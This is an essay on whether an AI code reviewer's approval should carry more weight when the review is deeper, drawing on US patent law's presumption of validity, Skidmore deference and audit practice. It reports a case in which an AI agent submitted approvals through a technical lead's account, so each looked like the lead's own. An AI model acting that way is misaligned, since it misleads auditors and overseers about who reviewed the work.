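# How much weight an AI reviewer's approval should carry, and how review depth should set it

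## What an approval does and what it means to defer to one

An approval is a reviewer's recorded decision that something may go ahead or meets a standard. People used to make nearly all such decisions, but AI systems now make a growing share. They approve changes to computer programs, help auditors inspect other AI models and check work against written rules. In September 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub began letting its AI reviewer, Copilot, approve pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program. These approvals count toward the number a project requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web company Vercel, describes an agent that already approves more than half of the changes to the company's largest codebase.

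Anyone who relies on an approval has to decide how much weight to give it. One natural answer is that an approval based on a deeper review should carry more weight, be harder to overturn or last longer. Courts and scholars have argued about a closely related question, how much to trust a granted patent, since at least the 1930s.

### Two approvals that look the same

Suppose an engineer at a company submits a change to how its card payment software rounds refunds. An AI reviewer reads the altered lines, the title and the description, and approves the change after thirty seconds. A colleague submits a change to how the software retries failed card charges. Another AI reviewer builds the program, runs it and its tests for two hours, tries declined cards and dropped connections, and approves the change too. The company's log records both approvals in the same form, with a reviewer's name, a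 time and the word "approved".

A month later, customers complain about wrong amounts on their statements. The engineer on call suspects two approved changes but can't tell which to check first, because the log records only that both were approved. The company had the details of each review at the time, and anyone who had watched both would start with the refunds. The company's auditor wants to recheck a few approvals and has to choose them without knowing how each change was reviewed. Then the card processor updates its interface, and nobody notices that the two-hour approval depended on tests against the old one, because nobody recorded the tests.

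The case is invented, but its parts are real. Vercel's reviewer works from the changed lines, title and description, cannot run code, and costs about five cents per review. Vercel sends payment changes to a person, so it would not have let the refund change through this way. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, describes a deeper review in which several specialised agents split the work and trace how a change affects the rest of the program. In one trial, that system flagged a one-line text edit. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they saw that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

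An approval record can also omit who reviewed a change and what conditions they set. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where GitHub stored an account, a version, a status and a time for each approval. In the first half of October 2026, 263 changes entered the main codebase, excluding routine bot updates. Of these, 71 had only approvals that an AI agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and each approval looked like the lead's own. An engineer at the same firm approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix to a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Human reviewers can leave just as little information. Vercel found that more than half of its human approvals had no comment.

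### Deference, presumption and proof

Deferring to an approval means relying on it instead of deciding the question yourself. A release system that ships anything with an approval defers completely, while an engineer who rereads the code and ignores the approval does not defer at all.

A well-known rule in American administrative law ties the weight of an agency's decision to how thoroughly the agency considered it. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), employees who stayed overnight to answer fire alarms wanted pay for the whole night, and a federal agency had a view on waiting time. Legal Planet's *After Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024) recounts that the Supreme Court held that this view did not bind the courts, but that they had good reason to consult it and its weight would depend partly on "the thoroughness evident in its consideration". The rule became more important in 2024, when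 the Court abolished a stronger doctrine that had required judges to accept any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute. Jacobi and Mickel describe how *Skidmore* went from a backup to the main way an agency's reading can still help a litigant.

McGinnis and Pillari (2026) argue in *Against Deferential Skidmore* that the rule should not involve deference at all. If judges add weight for the agency's expertise, they say, the government gets an advantage in court that no private party could earn. The difference between being persuaded and deferring matters outside law too. An engineer who reads the two-hour reviewer's test results and agrees with them has been persuaded, and needs no rule about deference. Deference starts when the reader cannot check the evidence, or has no time to, and must rely on a record of the review's depth instead.

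Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes a presumption as a practical instruction to act as if something is true unless a certain burden of evidence against it is met. The official note to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) says that a presumption is a way of handling evidence and is not itself evidence. A presumption may rest on probability, convenience or social policy. Courts presume that a posted letter arrived partly because letters usually do, and partly because the sender would struggle to prove it. A company might likewise presume that approved code is sound because it usually is, or because checking everything twice costs too much. Deeper reviews strengthen only the first of these reasons.

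Most presumptions are rebuttable, meaning that enough contrary evidence defeats them. Lawyers also speak of conclusive presumptions, which no evidence can defeat, but the North Dakota note treats these as ordinary rules of law with a misleading name. Similarly, if the payment company forbade anyone to reopen an approved change, "approved" would only mean "allowed", regardless of what the code did.

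Rebutting an approval means overturning it, which raises the questions of who must prove what and how convincingly. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Microsoft Corp. v. i4i Ltd. Partnership* (2011) distinguishes the burden of proof, which is about who must persuade, from the standard of proof, which is about how much certainty that party must produce. A lighter burden requires a party only to bring forward some evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption in a US civil case places only this lighter burden on the opponent. North Dakota's version requires the opponent to disprove the presumed fact.

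The two approaches can give different results in close cases. Suppose an engineer finds a log entry that could point to a flaw in the retry code or to an error at the bank. Under the federal approach, if the entry would allow a reasonable person to find a flaw, the presumption in favour of the approval disappears, and whoever originally had the burden of proving the change sound must now prove it. Under North Dakota's approach, the approval stands unless a flaw is more likely than not, so it stands even if the two explanations are equally likely.

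The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. "Clear and convincing evidence" falls between them, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *Microsoft v. i4i* (2011). Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, describes choosing a standard as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court that wants to minimise expected harm should convict only when the probability of guilt, *p*, satisfies *p* > 10(1 − *p*). This means *p* > 10/11, which is close to the 90% Ross reports.

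For payment code, by contrast, leaving a flawed change in place is probably worse than withdrawing a sound one. If it is ten times as bad, the company should withdraw the change once the probability of a flaw passes 1/11, about 9%. Review depth does not change that threshold. The two-hour review makes a flaw less probable before any complaint arrives, so the probability of a flaw after the same complaint is also lower. An institution can therefore take depth into account without raising the standard of proof.

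### Depth and detection

Review depth is how much the reviewer could see, how much of that they checked, what methods they used and how much effort they made. Time alone is a poor guide to depth, since a reviewer can spend two hours running the wrong tests. Readers of an approval want to know the detection rate, which is the share of real flaws that a given kind of review finds. A false approval is an approval of something with a flaw that the review was meant to find but missed.

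The chance that an approved change is seriously flawed depends on the reviewer's detection rate. Suppose five of 100 changes are seriously flawed and the reviewer never rejects sound work. At a detection rate of 20%, it catches one flawed change and approves 99 changes, four of them flawed, so about 4% of approved changes are flawed. At a rate of 80%, it catches four and approves 96, one of them flawed, which lowers the share to about 1%.

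But if the weaker reviewer gets 1,000 changes to page colours, again with only five flawed, it approves 999, including four flawed ones, so each approval has a 0.4% risk of being wrong. Its quick approvals of harmless work now deserve more trust than the stronger reviewer's approvals of dangerous work. The difference comes entirely from which cases each reviewer received. Statisticians call this a selection effect, and it can make any simple comparison of how deep and shallow approvals turned out misleading.

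### Weight, rebuttal and expiry

Review depth could affect three properties of an approval: its weight, meaning how much it counts while it stands; how hard it is to rebut; and its expiry, the point at which it stops counting unless someone renews it. The payment company could set each one separately, though people tend to treat them all as "trust".

It could give the two-hour approval enough weight to send code straight to customers, and still let any engineer overturn it with a single failing test. It could let the 30-second approval open only an internal test system, and allow no challenges to it there because a mistake would do almost no harm. The deeper approval might even expire sooner. The two-hour approval depends on how the card processor behaved that afternoon, so it goes stale when the processor changes something. An update at the processor doesn't affect the 30-second approval,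 which depended only on the text of the change.

Existing systems already mix these settings. Where administrators permit it, a Copilot approval counts toward the required number regardless of how thorough the review was, but GitHub cancels it as soon as someone adds new code. Under *Skidmore*, courts give an agency's interpretation more weight when the agency considered the question more thoroughly, and that weight has no expiry date. US courts presume every granted patent valid and require clear and convincing evidence from anyone who challenges its validity in court, regardless of how much evidence the patent office saw.

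### Who relies on the result

In code review, the reviewer approves one exact version of a change before it merges into the shared program. Often a machine then acts on the approval. At Bashi AI, code that reached the production branch went live automatically. Colleagues build on the approval, auditors rely on it, and customers depend on it without knowing it exists. Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and had chosen approvals by someone other than the author as its evidence that it controlled changes. Of the 71 changes that relied on agent-submitted approvals, 43 had reached production by mid-October, and Manji expects an auditor to take those approvals to be the technical lead's own. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding AI approval to confirm that they would accept the evidence.

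A model audit approves claims about an AI developer's safety and security. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify such claims with deep access to confidential information, on behalf of users, investors, insurers and policymakers who cannot check for themselves. They define four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At the lowest, auditors test one system for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements at face value. The highest, which is not yet feasible, would catch deliberate deception. Their sample conclusion for the lowest level begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", so readers can see how deep the review was. People currently do most of this work, with AI in a supporting role, such as summarising material too sensitive for a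 company to share directly.

In a compliance check, the reviewer confirms that a piece of work follows a written rule. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on a proposed change, one of which checks it against the company's internal engineering rules. The system can then approve or block the change. Managers, regulators and business customers rely on such checks, often without seeing the work. The approval covers only the written rules, so a change to refund code can satisfy all of them and still round amounts the wrong way. Some compliance checks, such as SOC 2 audits, can also use earlier approvals as evidence, so a shallow code review may support a formal finding by someone who doesn't know how shallow the review was.

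### What patents can and cannot teach

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Whether an invention qualifies depends largely on the prior art, meaning what was already publicly known. For example, a bicycle bell that also powers a lamp lacks novelty if an old catalogue shows exactly that device. If one catalogue shows a bell with a small generator and another shows a generator that runs a lamp, the combination is new, but it still can't be patented if a skilled mechanic would have found it obvious. Obviousness takes more judgement to assess than novelty.

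Under a system of examination, an official searches the prior art and judges the invention against these tests before granting an examined right. Under registration, the office checks the paperwork and fees, makes little or no judgement of the invention, and grants a registered right. The two payment approvals differ in a similar way, except that patent law has a different name for each result.

AI reviewers also resemble patent offices in that both issue many approvals, spend little time on each, and rarely have them scrutinized later. The Harvard comment cites a 2001 estimate by the legal scholar Mark Lemley that an examiner spends eighteen hours on each application, spread over two to three years. Only a small minority of patents then face a serious test in court, where an opponent with money at stake looks for whatever the examiner missed. AI review has a much shorter history to learn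 from.

The comparison with patents is weakest on who bears the consequences. A patent binds outsiders, and a competitor who took no part in the examination may have to pay damages or abandon a product. How easily a patent can be rebutted is therefore partly a matter of fairness to that competitor. An approval of code mostly binds the organisation that gave it, which can withdraw the change the same day without having to give anyone a hearing. Arguments for making patents hard to overturn, such as the patent owner's argument in *i4i* that weaker protection would discourage inventors from disclosing their work, therefore have little force for code approvals. Code approvals can still affect outsiders, though, such as the customer with the wrong refund. Model audits fall somewhere between, since insurers and buyers rely on them without being bound by them.

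A patent's text stays largely fixed after grant, while software changes daily, so expiry matters far more for approvals of code. There is also less reason to rely on an old AI approval, because a second AI review may cost only a few cents, while a second patent examination is slow and expensive. But rerunning the same model may only repeat its error, and one model may make the same mistake across thousands of approvals, whereas many patent examiners make many different mistakes.

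## The dispute over presuming that granted patents are valid

American courts strongly presume that every granted patent is valid. Judges developed this presumption in the nineteenth century, Congress put it into a statute in 1952, and in 2011 the Supreme Court settled how much evidence it takes to defeat it. Critics want the protection to depend on how thoroughly the patent was reviewed.

### From a duty of office to a rule of proof

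In 1831 James Stimpson patented a way of taking railway carriages round tight curves, such as street corners. His written description was defective, so he gave up the patent and received a corrected one in 1835. He then sued a railway company and won $3,250. The company objected that the new patent did not show on its face that he had met the legal conditions for a replacement.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philadelphia and Trenton Railroad Co. v. James Stimpson* (1840), Justice Joseph Story rejected the objection. He reasoned that the law presumes public officers do their duty until someone proves otherwise, and that when it makes an officer the judge of certain proofs, no other tribunal may weigh them again. This reasoning does not depend on how carefully the officer looked. Before 1836, officials granted patents without testing whether the inventions were new. The applicant swore that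 he was the true inventor, and courts took the patent as initial evidence that he was. Stimpson's own lawyer said that the patent let his client sue, but that "every question of merit is still open".

Later courts made the presumption much harder to rebut, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor recounts in her opinion in *Microsoft v. i4i*. In 1874 the Supreme Court resolved "every reasonable doubt" against a challenger who said that someone else had made the invention first. In 1934 Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a challenger fails unless his evidence has "more than a dubious preponderance". Cardozo thought the presumption held for any regularly issued patent, and "even more obviously" for one issued after a hearing of all the rival claimants. He thought deeper review made an already strong presumption stronger, but he never suggested that a shallow review should make it weak.

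One judge, however, wrote in 1947 that recent decisions had left the presumption as thin as "the shadow of a wraith". Congress enacted section 282 of the Patent Act five years later. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presumption of validity; defenses*, begins "A patent shall be presumed valid" and puts the burden of proving otherwise on the challenger. The presumption applies separately to each claim (one of the numbered sentences that define what the owner controls), so one claim can be found invalid while others stand. Congress did not state a standard of proof. The only explanation in an official note is that the paragraph "declares the existing presumption", so later courts had to work out what that presumption had been.

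### Evidence the examiner never saw

The hardest cases involve prior art that the patent office missed. In *American Hoist & Derrick Co. v. Sowa & Sons, Inc.* (Rich, 1984), the patent covered a heavy-duty shackle for anchor lines. The defendant found earlier shackles that the examiner had not considered, and a jury decided the design was obvious. The trial judge agreed and reasoned that the presumption "disappears" when the office lacked relevant prior art, because a court then has no expert judgment to rely on.

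Giles Rich, who wrote the appeal court's opinion and had been a principal drafter of the 1952 Act, disagreed. He held that the challenger's burden never changes and always requires clear evidence. But a court considering evidence the patent office did not see does not have to disagree with the office, so that evidence can "carry more weight" toward meeting the burden. The shackle case also shows that a patent is not necessarily bad because the office missed evidence. When the defendant produced the earlier shackles, the owner asked the office to examine its patent again. Shortly after the jury's verdict, the office allowed the claims again, with a clarification to one of the three in dispute.

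The Supreme Court seemed to lean the other way in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about obviousness. It remarked that the reason for the presumption, that an expert office has approved the claim, "seems much diminished" when the office never saw the evidence. Microsoft based its argument in *i4i* on that remark.

The software company i4i owned a patent on storing a document's content separately from the codes that describe its structure, and it sued Microsoft over certain versions of Word. Microsoft replied that i4i had sold a program called S4 more than a year before applying for the patent, which would make the patent invalid if S4 contained the invention. Both sides agreed about the sale, but S4's source code no longer existed, so the dispute depended largely on the memory of S4's two inventors, who were also the inventors named on the patent. Both testified that S4 did not contain the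 key idea. The patent examiner had never seen S4. Microsoft asked the trial judge to let it prove invalidity by showing that it was more likely than not. The judge refused, and the jury found for i4i.

The Supreme Court upheld the result. Sotomayor reasoned that Congress adopts the settled meaning of a phrase it borrows from judge-made law, and that by 1952 the settled meaning of "presumed valid" included a heavy standard of proof. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that the phrase had a settled meaning, but he reached the same outcome because Congress had said nothing to change the older rule.

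The Court also refused to lower the standard only for evidence the examiner had not seen. Under such a rule, the parties in each case would have to argue over what the examiner had considered, and the file often could not settle the question because the office tells examiners to cite only the best references. But the Court accepted that the office's judgment "may lose significant force" when the office lacked important facts. It said that if a party asks, judges should usually tell juries they may take this into account, but Microsoft had asked too late.

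A fixed standard can still give different results. Courts put no number on "clear and convincing", but suppose it means 75%. A juror initially thinks a patent has a 30% chance of being invalid. The challenger then produces an old catalogue of a kind that is eight times as likely to exist if the patent is invalid than if it is valid. The odds of invalidity rise from 3:7 to 24:7, a 77% probability, so the challenger wins.

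Now suppose the examiner had read the catalogue and granted the patent anyway. That decision is also evidence. If an examiner who has read such a catalogue is half as likely to grant an invalid patent as a valid one, the odds of invalidity drop to 12:7, a probability of 63%, and the challenger loses. If a more thorough examiner is only a tenth as likely to grant an invalid patent as a valid one, the probability of invalidity falls to about 26%.

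Microsoft's version would have changed the outcome in closer cases. If the unseen catalogue were only three times as likely to exist for an invalid patent as for a valid one, the probability of invalidity would be 56%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard but falls well short of "clear and convincing".

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, wrote that the strict standard applies only to disputed facts, such as when a product first went on sale, and not to how the law applies to those facts. Whether a known device makes an invention obvious would often fall outside the standard. Gugliuzza (2022), in *Patent Law's Deference Paradox*, finds that trial courts usually apply it to the whole question of validity anyway. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears all US patent appeals, often states Breyer's version but does not follow it consistently. His distinction would also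 make sense for AI approvals, because a reviewer's log can be good evidence that a test ran and passed but much weaker evidence that it was the right test.

### Why a short examination can be sensible

Mark Lemley argued in 2001 against examining all patents more carefully to prevent bad ones. He called his argument "rational ignorance", meaning that it can be reasonable not to learn something when learning it costs more than it is worth. *What to Do about Bad Patents* (Lemley, Lichtman and Sampat, 2006) gives a short version of the argument. The patent office has granted patents on exercising a cat with a laser pointer and on communicating faster than light, but the paper argues that these don't matter because nobody will ever be sued over them. It says that most patents cover failed products, served only to impress investors, or were "lottery tickets" on an industry that might take off,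 and that nobody will license or enforce them.

Suppose that only 20 out of 1,000 patents will ever matter. Adding 18 hours to each examination, which would double the average at the time, would take 18,000 hours, and 17,640 of those would go to patents that nobody will use. If the office could wait until it knew which 20 mattered, it could give each of them 900 hours for the same total effort.

A gap in the argument, which its proponents partly acknowledge, is that a bad patent can do damage without reaching a courtroom. A company may pay for a licence it doesn't need when that is cheaper than a lawsuit. Lemley and colleagues accept that overbroad internet patents impose "an implicit tax on consumers". Checking patents later works only if someone does it, and a strong presumption of validity makes that harder. Lemley therefore defended short examinations but attacked the presumption, which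 he said "has little if any basis in fact", since examiners regularly miss the most relevant prior art.

### Presumptions that applicants have to earn

In *Rethinking Patent Law's Presumption of Validity* (2007), Lichtman and Lemley proposed giving a patent a weak presumption of validity when the office grants it, and a strong one only after it survives one of several intensive reviews. The 2006 article describes how a patent would move between these two levels.

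An ordinary patent would stay as cheap and quick to get, but it would help its owner much less in court. A challenger would only have to show that the patent was more likely invalid than valid, as with trademarks and copyrights, or a court might decide its validity without deferring to the grant at all.

An applicant who wanted more could then pay for a thorough examination, which Lemley and colleagues call "gold-plating" the patent, and a patent that passed would earn the strong presumption. Applicants know better than the office which of their inventions may become valuable, so the office could use their willingness to pay to decide where to spend its time, without having to predict the market. Suppose the review costs $50,000 and the strong presumption is worth $1 million to an owner who ends up enforcing the patent. An applicant who sees a one-in-fifty chance of enforcing it expects to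 gain only $20,000 from the presumption, so they keep the ordinary grant. If the chance is one in four, the expected gain is $250,000 and the applicant pays for the review.

Some patents become important only after the applicant has declined to pay for a thorough review, and some applicants would avoid one because they suspect their patents would fail. In these cases, competitors could request and fund the review soon after the grant. They know which patents threaten them and often have the best evidence against those patents. A patent that survived their challenge would receive much the same strong presumption of validity as a gold-plated one.

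The strong presumption would therefore depend on what happened to the particular patent, and official approval alone would not be enough. An engineering team could copy most of this. It could give every change a light review by default and, for code that many other programs will use, let the author or anyone who depends on the code request a deeper one.

### Objections to two levels

A fee for stronger rights favours applicants with money. A large company could pay it for every patent it cared about, while an inventor working alone might have to defend her only patent with a weak presumption of validity. Investors could then give less weight to ordinary grants, which matter a good deal to small firms. IPWatchdog's *Why the USPTO Should Introduce an Automatic Allowance Option* (2026) cites research by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist comparing start-ups that won a first patent with similar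 ones that narrowly missed. The winners were 47% more likely to raise venture capital in the following years.

The best reply is that the present system is also hard on small firms, since many of them have bad patents asserted against them and cannot afford to produce clear and convincing evidence. An inventor with one patent also has only one review to pay for, and the office could discount the fee. But cheaper reviews attract less important patents, so a discount that made the proposal fairer would also make it less selective and weaken its signal.

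A weak presumption might also encourage companies to copy an invention first and contest its patent later, even when the patent is good. But challengers would still carry the burden of proof and pay their own lawyers, and an owner who feared such challenges could buy the more thorough review. Lemley and colleagues expect a weak presumption to help by discouraging speculative applications, since an ordinary grant would be worth less in court. There is no reliable estimate of either effect, and the balance probably differs between industries.

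i4i and its supporters, who included the US government, defended the strong standard on the ground that a lay jury should not lightly overturn an expert agency. This is a good argument when the examiner considered the same evidence and explained what was wrong with it. It is a poor one when the examiner never saw the evidence, because nobody then applied any expertise to it. Juries also hear from both sides at length, while an examiner hears only from the applicant.

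If gold-plating brought in money, and applicants stopped paying for it once too many of them failed, patent officials would have a reason to approve most of what they reviewed. Charging the same fee whatever the result would remove the most direct reward for approval, but the office would still want repeat customers. Challenges by competitors carry a similar danger. Lemley and colleagues concede that "the whole process will collapse" if an applicant can get a friend to bring a feeble challenge and come away with a strong presumption. They answer that people can game any legal system and that two levels would still be better than what exists. That answer seems too relaxed, because a fake deep review does more harm than an honest shallow one by giving a bad patent the protection meant for the best.

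The legal scholars Scott Kieff and Alan Devlin defended a single rule. In the subtitle of a 2009 article, Kieff asked how two rules could work if one doesn't suit every patent. He preferred to leave validity to litigation, where a court can examine the particular patent. The court in *i4i* also raised a practical problem, which is that a variable standard gives the parties one more issue to dispute.

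This last objection is stronger against Microsoft's proposal than against Lichtman and Lemley's. Microsoft's standard would have depended on whether an examiner had considered a particular document, which can be impossible to find out years later, whereas there is a record of whether a patent went through a paid review. Kieff's question is harder to answer, since a thorough review of one issue may have barely covered another, and a single gold label wouldn't show the difference. Two levels make sense only if the deeper review covers most of what could be wrong.

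### Whether the standard changes verdicts

Jurors' verdicts may depend on the standard of proof they are given. Gugliuzza reports a 2013 experiment in which David Schwartz and Christopher Seaman gave participants a hypothetical patent infringement case. Participants told to use "more likely than not" found the patent invalid more often than those told to require clear and convincing evidence. Schwartz and Seaman also tested the clear and convincing standard with an added instruction about evidence the patent office had not seen, of the kind the Supreme Court recommended in *i4i*. They concluded that the addition may in effect lower the standard back to "more likely than not".

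So the wording does seem to affect decisions, at least in an experiment. The second finding is awkward for the Supreme Court, which refused to lower the standard for new evidence but endorsed an instruction that may have the same effect. It is more encouraging for anyone designing an approval system, because telling people plainly what a reviewer did not see may affect their judgment as much as changing the formal rule.

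Evidence from appeals is less clear. Matthew Sipe found that the Federal Circuit upheld only 67.7% of factual rulings on patent validity, but about 87% of rulings on questions that it treats as law or as a mixture of law and fact. One would expect the opposite, because appeal judges are supposed to defer to trial courts on facts and decide questions of law afresh. Litigants' choices about what to appeal could explain some of this, since they may bring their weakest legal arguments more readily. The figures also concern judges reviewing judges, not a jury weighing an examiner's decision. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a label such as "strong deference" will have the effect its designers intend.

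### Deference in the wrong place

Gugliuzza accepts much of the case against the presumption but thinks the larger problem is where American law puts its deference. It defers most to an examiner's decision to grant a patent, which one person makes in a matter of hours after hearing only from the applicant. The examiner must grant the patent unless she can show why the invention does not deserve one. A refused applicant can appeal, but nobody can appeal a grant at that stage, so an examiner who wants to avoid being overruled has a reason to grant. A defendant sued years later must still prove the patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence.

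The office also has a Patent Trial and Appeal Board, whose panels of at least three specialist judges can reconsider a patent after hearing evidence from both sides, and which gives written reasons. On appeal, the Federal Circuit may decide afresh whether the patent is valid, because the Supreme Court treats validity as ultimately a question of law. The more careful decision therefore gets less deference. Gugliuzza calls this a paradox and says the framework is "exactly backwards".

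Having to give reasons puts the Board at a further disadvantage, because it gives the appeal court specific findings to disagree with. He cites Rebecca Eisenberg's observation that a jury usually just announces who won, and the appeal court then assumes that the jury resolved the facts in the winner's favour. A system that treated AI approvals this way would reward reviewers for writing "approved" without giving reasons.

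Gugliuzza's remedy is to give both kinds of decision weight according to their thoroughness, as under *Skidmore*. He draws on *United States v. Mead* (2001), in which the Supreme Court considered whether to defer to a customs ruling that some day planners were "bound diaries" and so subject to a tariff. Customs issued between 10,000 and 15,000 such rulings a year from 46 offices. The Court thought it absurd to treat them as having the force of law, but held that a ruling might still deserve respect for its thoroughness, logic and expertise. Gugliuzza sees an obvious parallel with the patent office, which has more than 8,000 examiners and receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year.

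On Gugliuzza's scale, a court would usually give an examiner's grant no deference. It would give some if the examiner had already considered the same argument or if the application had been seriously contested. It would give more after a refused applicant's appeal to the Board, and the most after a full contest between the patent owner and a challenger. In most cases the Federal Circuit would uphold the Board as long as substantial evidence supported its decision. Lichtman and Lemley's scheme would fix a patent's level of deference before any lawsuit. Under Gugliuzza's, the court would look at how the patent office had handled the disputed issue, so one patent could receive deference on one point and none on another.

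This answers Kieff's objection better than a gold label does, but it brings back the Supreme Court's worry about arguments over the record. For ordinary grants, Gugliuzza would give juries a blunter instruction. Under one widely used model instruction, jurors hear that an examiner and an applicant may go back and forth for months or years, which is true but misleads them about how much work the examiner does. He would have judges tell jurors that examiners have limited time, that the process leans toward granting patents, and that the decision deserves weight only where the examiner considered the arguments the jury is hearing.

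He also admits that practice has started to move in the direction he favors. Surveys of recent decisions suggest that the Federal Circuit increasingly defers on obviousness, regardless of the standard it cites. The mismatch is therefore probably smaller in practice than the formal standards imply, although the court can still decide the question afresh. The treatment of the examiner's grant has not shifted in the same way, and *i4i* keeps the formal standard in place until Congress changes it.

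### AI search and automatic allowance

The case for rational ignorance depends on careful examination being expensive, and AI could make it cheaper. In October 2025 the US patent office began a pilot in which an internal AI tool searches for prior art before an examiner takes up the application. According to *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (Pfeiper, Pollack and Werber, 2026), the tool sends the applicant a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The applicant can ignore the list, amend the claims, ask to postpone the examination, or abandon the application and recover some fees. The office's director, John Squires, said the aim was for patents to be "born strong".

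An applicant who accepts a better search under the pilot does not get a stronger legal presumption of validity, because Section 282 already gives every patent the full presumption. The pilot's effect in court would come through the rule about new evidence. If a document was on the AI's list, the patent owner can argue that the office knew about it and that a jury should give it less weight.

A court should be slow to accept this argument. The office says that examiners will treat the listed documents "in the same manner as other documents in Office search files", and they don't have to record one unless they use it to reject a claim. The list therefore proves that a machine found a document, but not that anyone compared it with the invention, which is the gap in the record that troubled the Supreme Court in *i4i*. The search is also too narrow to have found S4, because it covers American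 and foreign patent documents but not products on sale.

Few applicants had volunteered by 16 April 2026. The office had aimed for about 1,600 applications but had received 169 petitions and granted 76. It waived the petition fee, doubled its target and extended the deadline to 1 June. The low numbers may partly reflect the rules, since applicants had to petition on the day they filed and many types of application did not qualify, but the incentives were also weak. Applicants who see a damaging document may have to disclose it formally, and if they narrow their claims in response, the change goes on the public record, where an opponent can use it in a later lawsuit. Lichtman and Lemley's proposal would have given applicants a stronger presumption of validity in return for taking that risk.

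In June 2026, John Powers proposed in IPWatchdog that some patent allowances be automated. Examiners often reject a broad claim but say they would accept a narrower claim that depends on it if the applicant rewrote it to stand alone. Applicants who agree must pay for the rewriting, which Powers estimates at $600 to $2,500, and then wait two weeks to three months for the examiner to look again. Under his proposal, the applicant's attorney would select the offer from a menu, software would rewrite the claim, and the patent office would automatically issue a notice of allowance.

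In a part of the plan that Powers calls more speculative, examiners would also suggest their own acceptable wording in their first response, marked so that applicants could adopt it in the same way. Readers objected that a claim can often be rewritten in more than one way, and that accepting the offer would not fix any other defects in the application, such as unclear wording or faulty drawings. Powers replied that applicants could review the standard version before the patent issued, and that menus could handle some of the smaller defects too.

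Powers does not propose a special presumption for these patents, so they would receive the ordinary one under section 282. This seems reasonable for the simple rewriting, because an examiner has already judged the narrower claim and the software should change only its form. The presumption seems harder to justify for wording that an examiner suggests early on. At present she sees the amended application again before allowing it and can notice that her suggestion doesn't work. Under the automatic version nobody at the office would review it again, yet a challenger would still need clear and convincing evidence to invalidate the patent.

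## What examination adds: examined and registered patent rights compared

Lichtman and Lemley want the strongest protection to go to patents that have survived an intensive review, and Gugliuzza wants courts to weigh a patent office's decision by its thoroughness. Both proposals assume that thorough review lets fewer bad patents through. Some countries have granted both examined and registered rights, so the two can be compared. In China, which has granted millions of both, examined rights survive challenges more often, but this is weak evidence for examination. Better evidence comes from cases in which the same invention was reviewed at two depths, or the same examiner conducted reviews at two depths.

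### When the United States only registered patents

From 1790 to 1793 a board of three senior officials, including Thomas Jefferson as Secretary of State, decided whether each invention was "sufficiently useful and important" to patent. On one day in 1791 the board gave patents to four rival steamboat inventors without deciding who had come first, and one inventor's investors soon quit. *Making Patents* (Swanson, 2020) also describes Jefferson's complaints about the time the work took. In 1793 Congress gave the work to a State Department clerk, who had to grant a patent to anyone who swore to be the true inventor, filed the right papers and paid $30.

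By April 1836 a Senate committee wanted to bring back examination. Its chairman, Ruggles, wrote in *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239* that people were copying patented machines in the Patent Office's own model room, making a trivial change, and applying for a patent in the next room. They then travelled around selling the rights by state, county and township to buyers who could not check them. Others patented things that had been in use for years and threatened to sue the users, most of whom paid. Ruggles estimated that people spent several hundred thousand dollars a year on void patents, but did not explain how he reached that figure.

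Ruggles thought void patents also hurt honest inventors, because they had so damaged the reputation of patents in general that even a patent for a real invention was worth little to its owner. The payment company with two identical "approved" entries in its log has a mild form of this problem, since readers who cannot tell a careful approval from a careless one will discount both.

Under registration, how closely the patent office looked at applications depended on who ran it. William Thornton, who ran it from 1802 to 1828, was a trained physician who considered himself a steamboat inventor, and he refused to act as a mere clerk. He warned applicants when he thought their inventions were old. If he had to issue such a patent anyway, he sometimes called its owner the "alleged" inventor or noted the earlier technology on the back. His successor, Thomas Jones, advised people to withdraw hopeless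 applications. John Craig, who followed Jones, refused even to read applications. Apart from Thornton's occasional notes, nothing on a patent showed how closely the office had reviewed it.

The 1836 Act introduced full-time technical examiners and let refused applicants appeal. Grants fell from 737 in 1835 to 435 in 1837. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that the office now allowed about 66% of applications, whereas before it had allowed nearly all of them. If that estimate holds for 1837, the office decided about 660 applications that year, so fewer applications account for roughly 80 of the 300 or so lost grants, and refusals account for the other 220 or so. The financial panic of 1837 may partly explain the drop in applications.

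The refusal rate doesn't show how well examiners detected undeserving applications, though, because nobody rechecked the refused inventions to see how many deserved a patent. Applicants insisted that many did. *Scientific American*, whose publisher also ran the country's largest patent agency, cited differences in allowance rates between examiners as proof that the result depended on who handled the application. One sign that buyers trusted the new patents more is a rise in patent transfers between owners. Swanson cites the economic historians Zorina Khan and Kenneth Sokoloff, who argue that this rise shows the patents' market value had increased.

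### What happens to challenged patents in China

China grants both kinds of right. An invention patent lasts 20 years, can cover a product or a method, and is granted only after a full examination for novelty and inventiveness (close to what American law calls non-obviousness). A utility model lasts 10 years, covers only the shape or structure of a product, and is granted after a preliminary check, usually within six to eight months.

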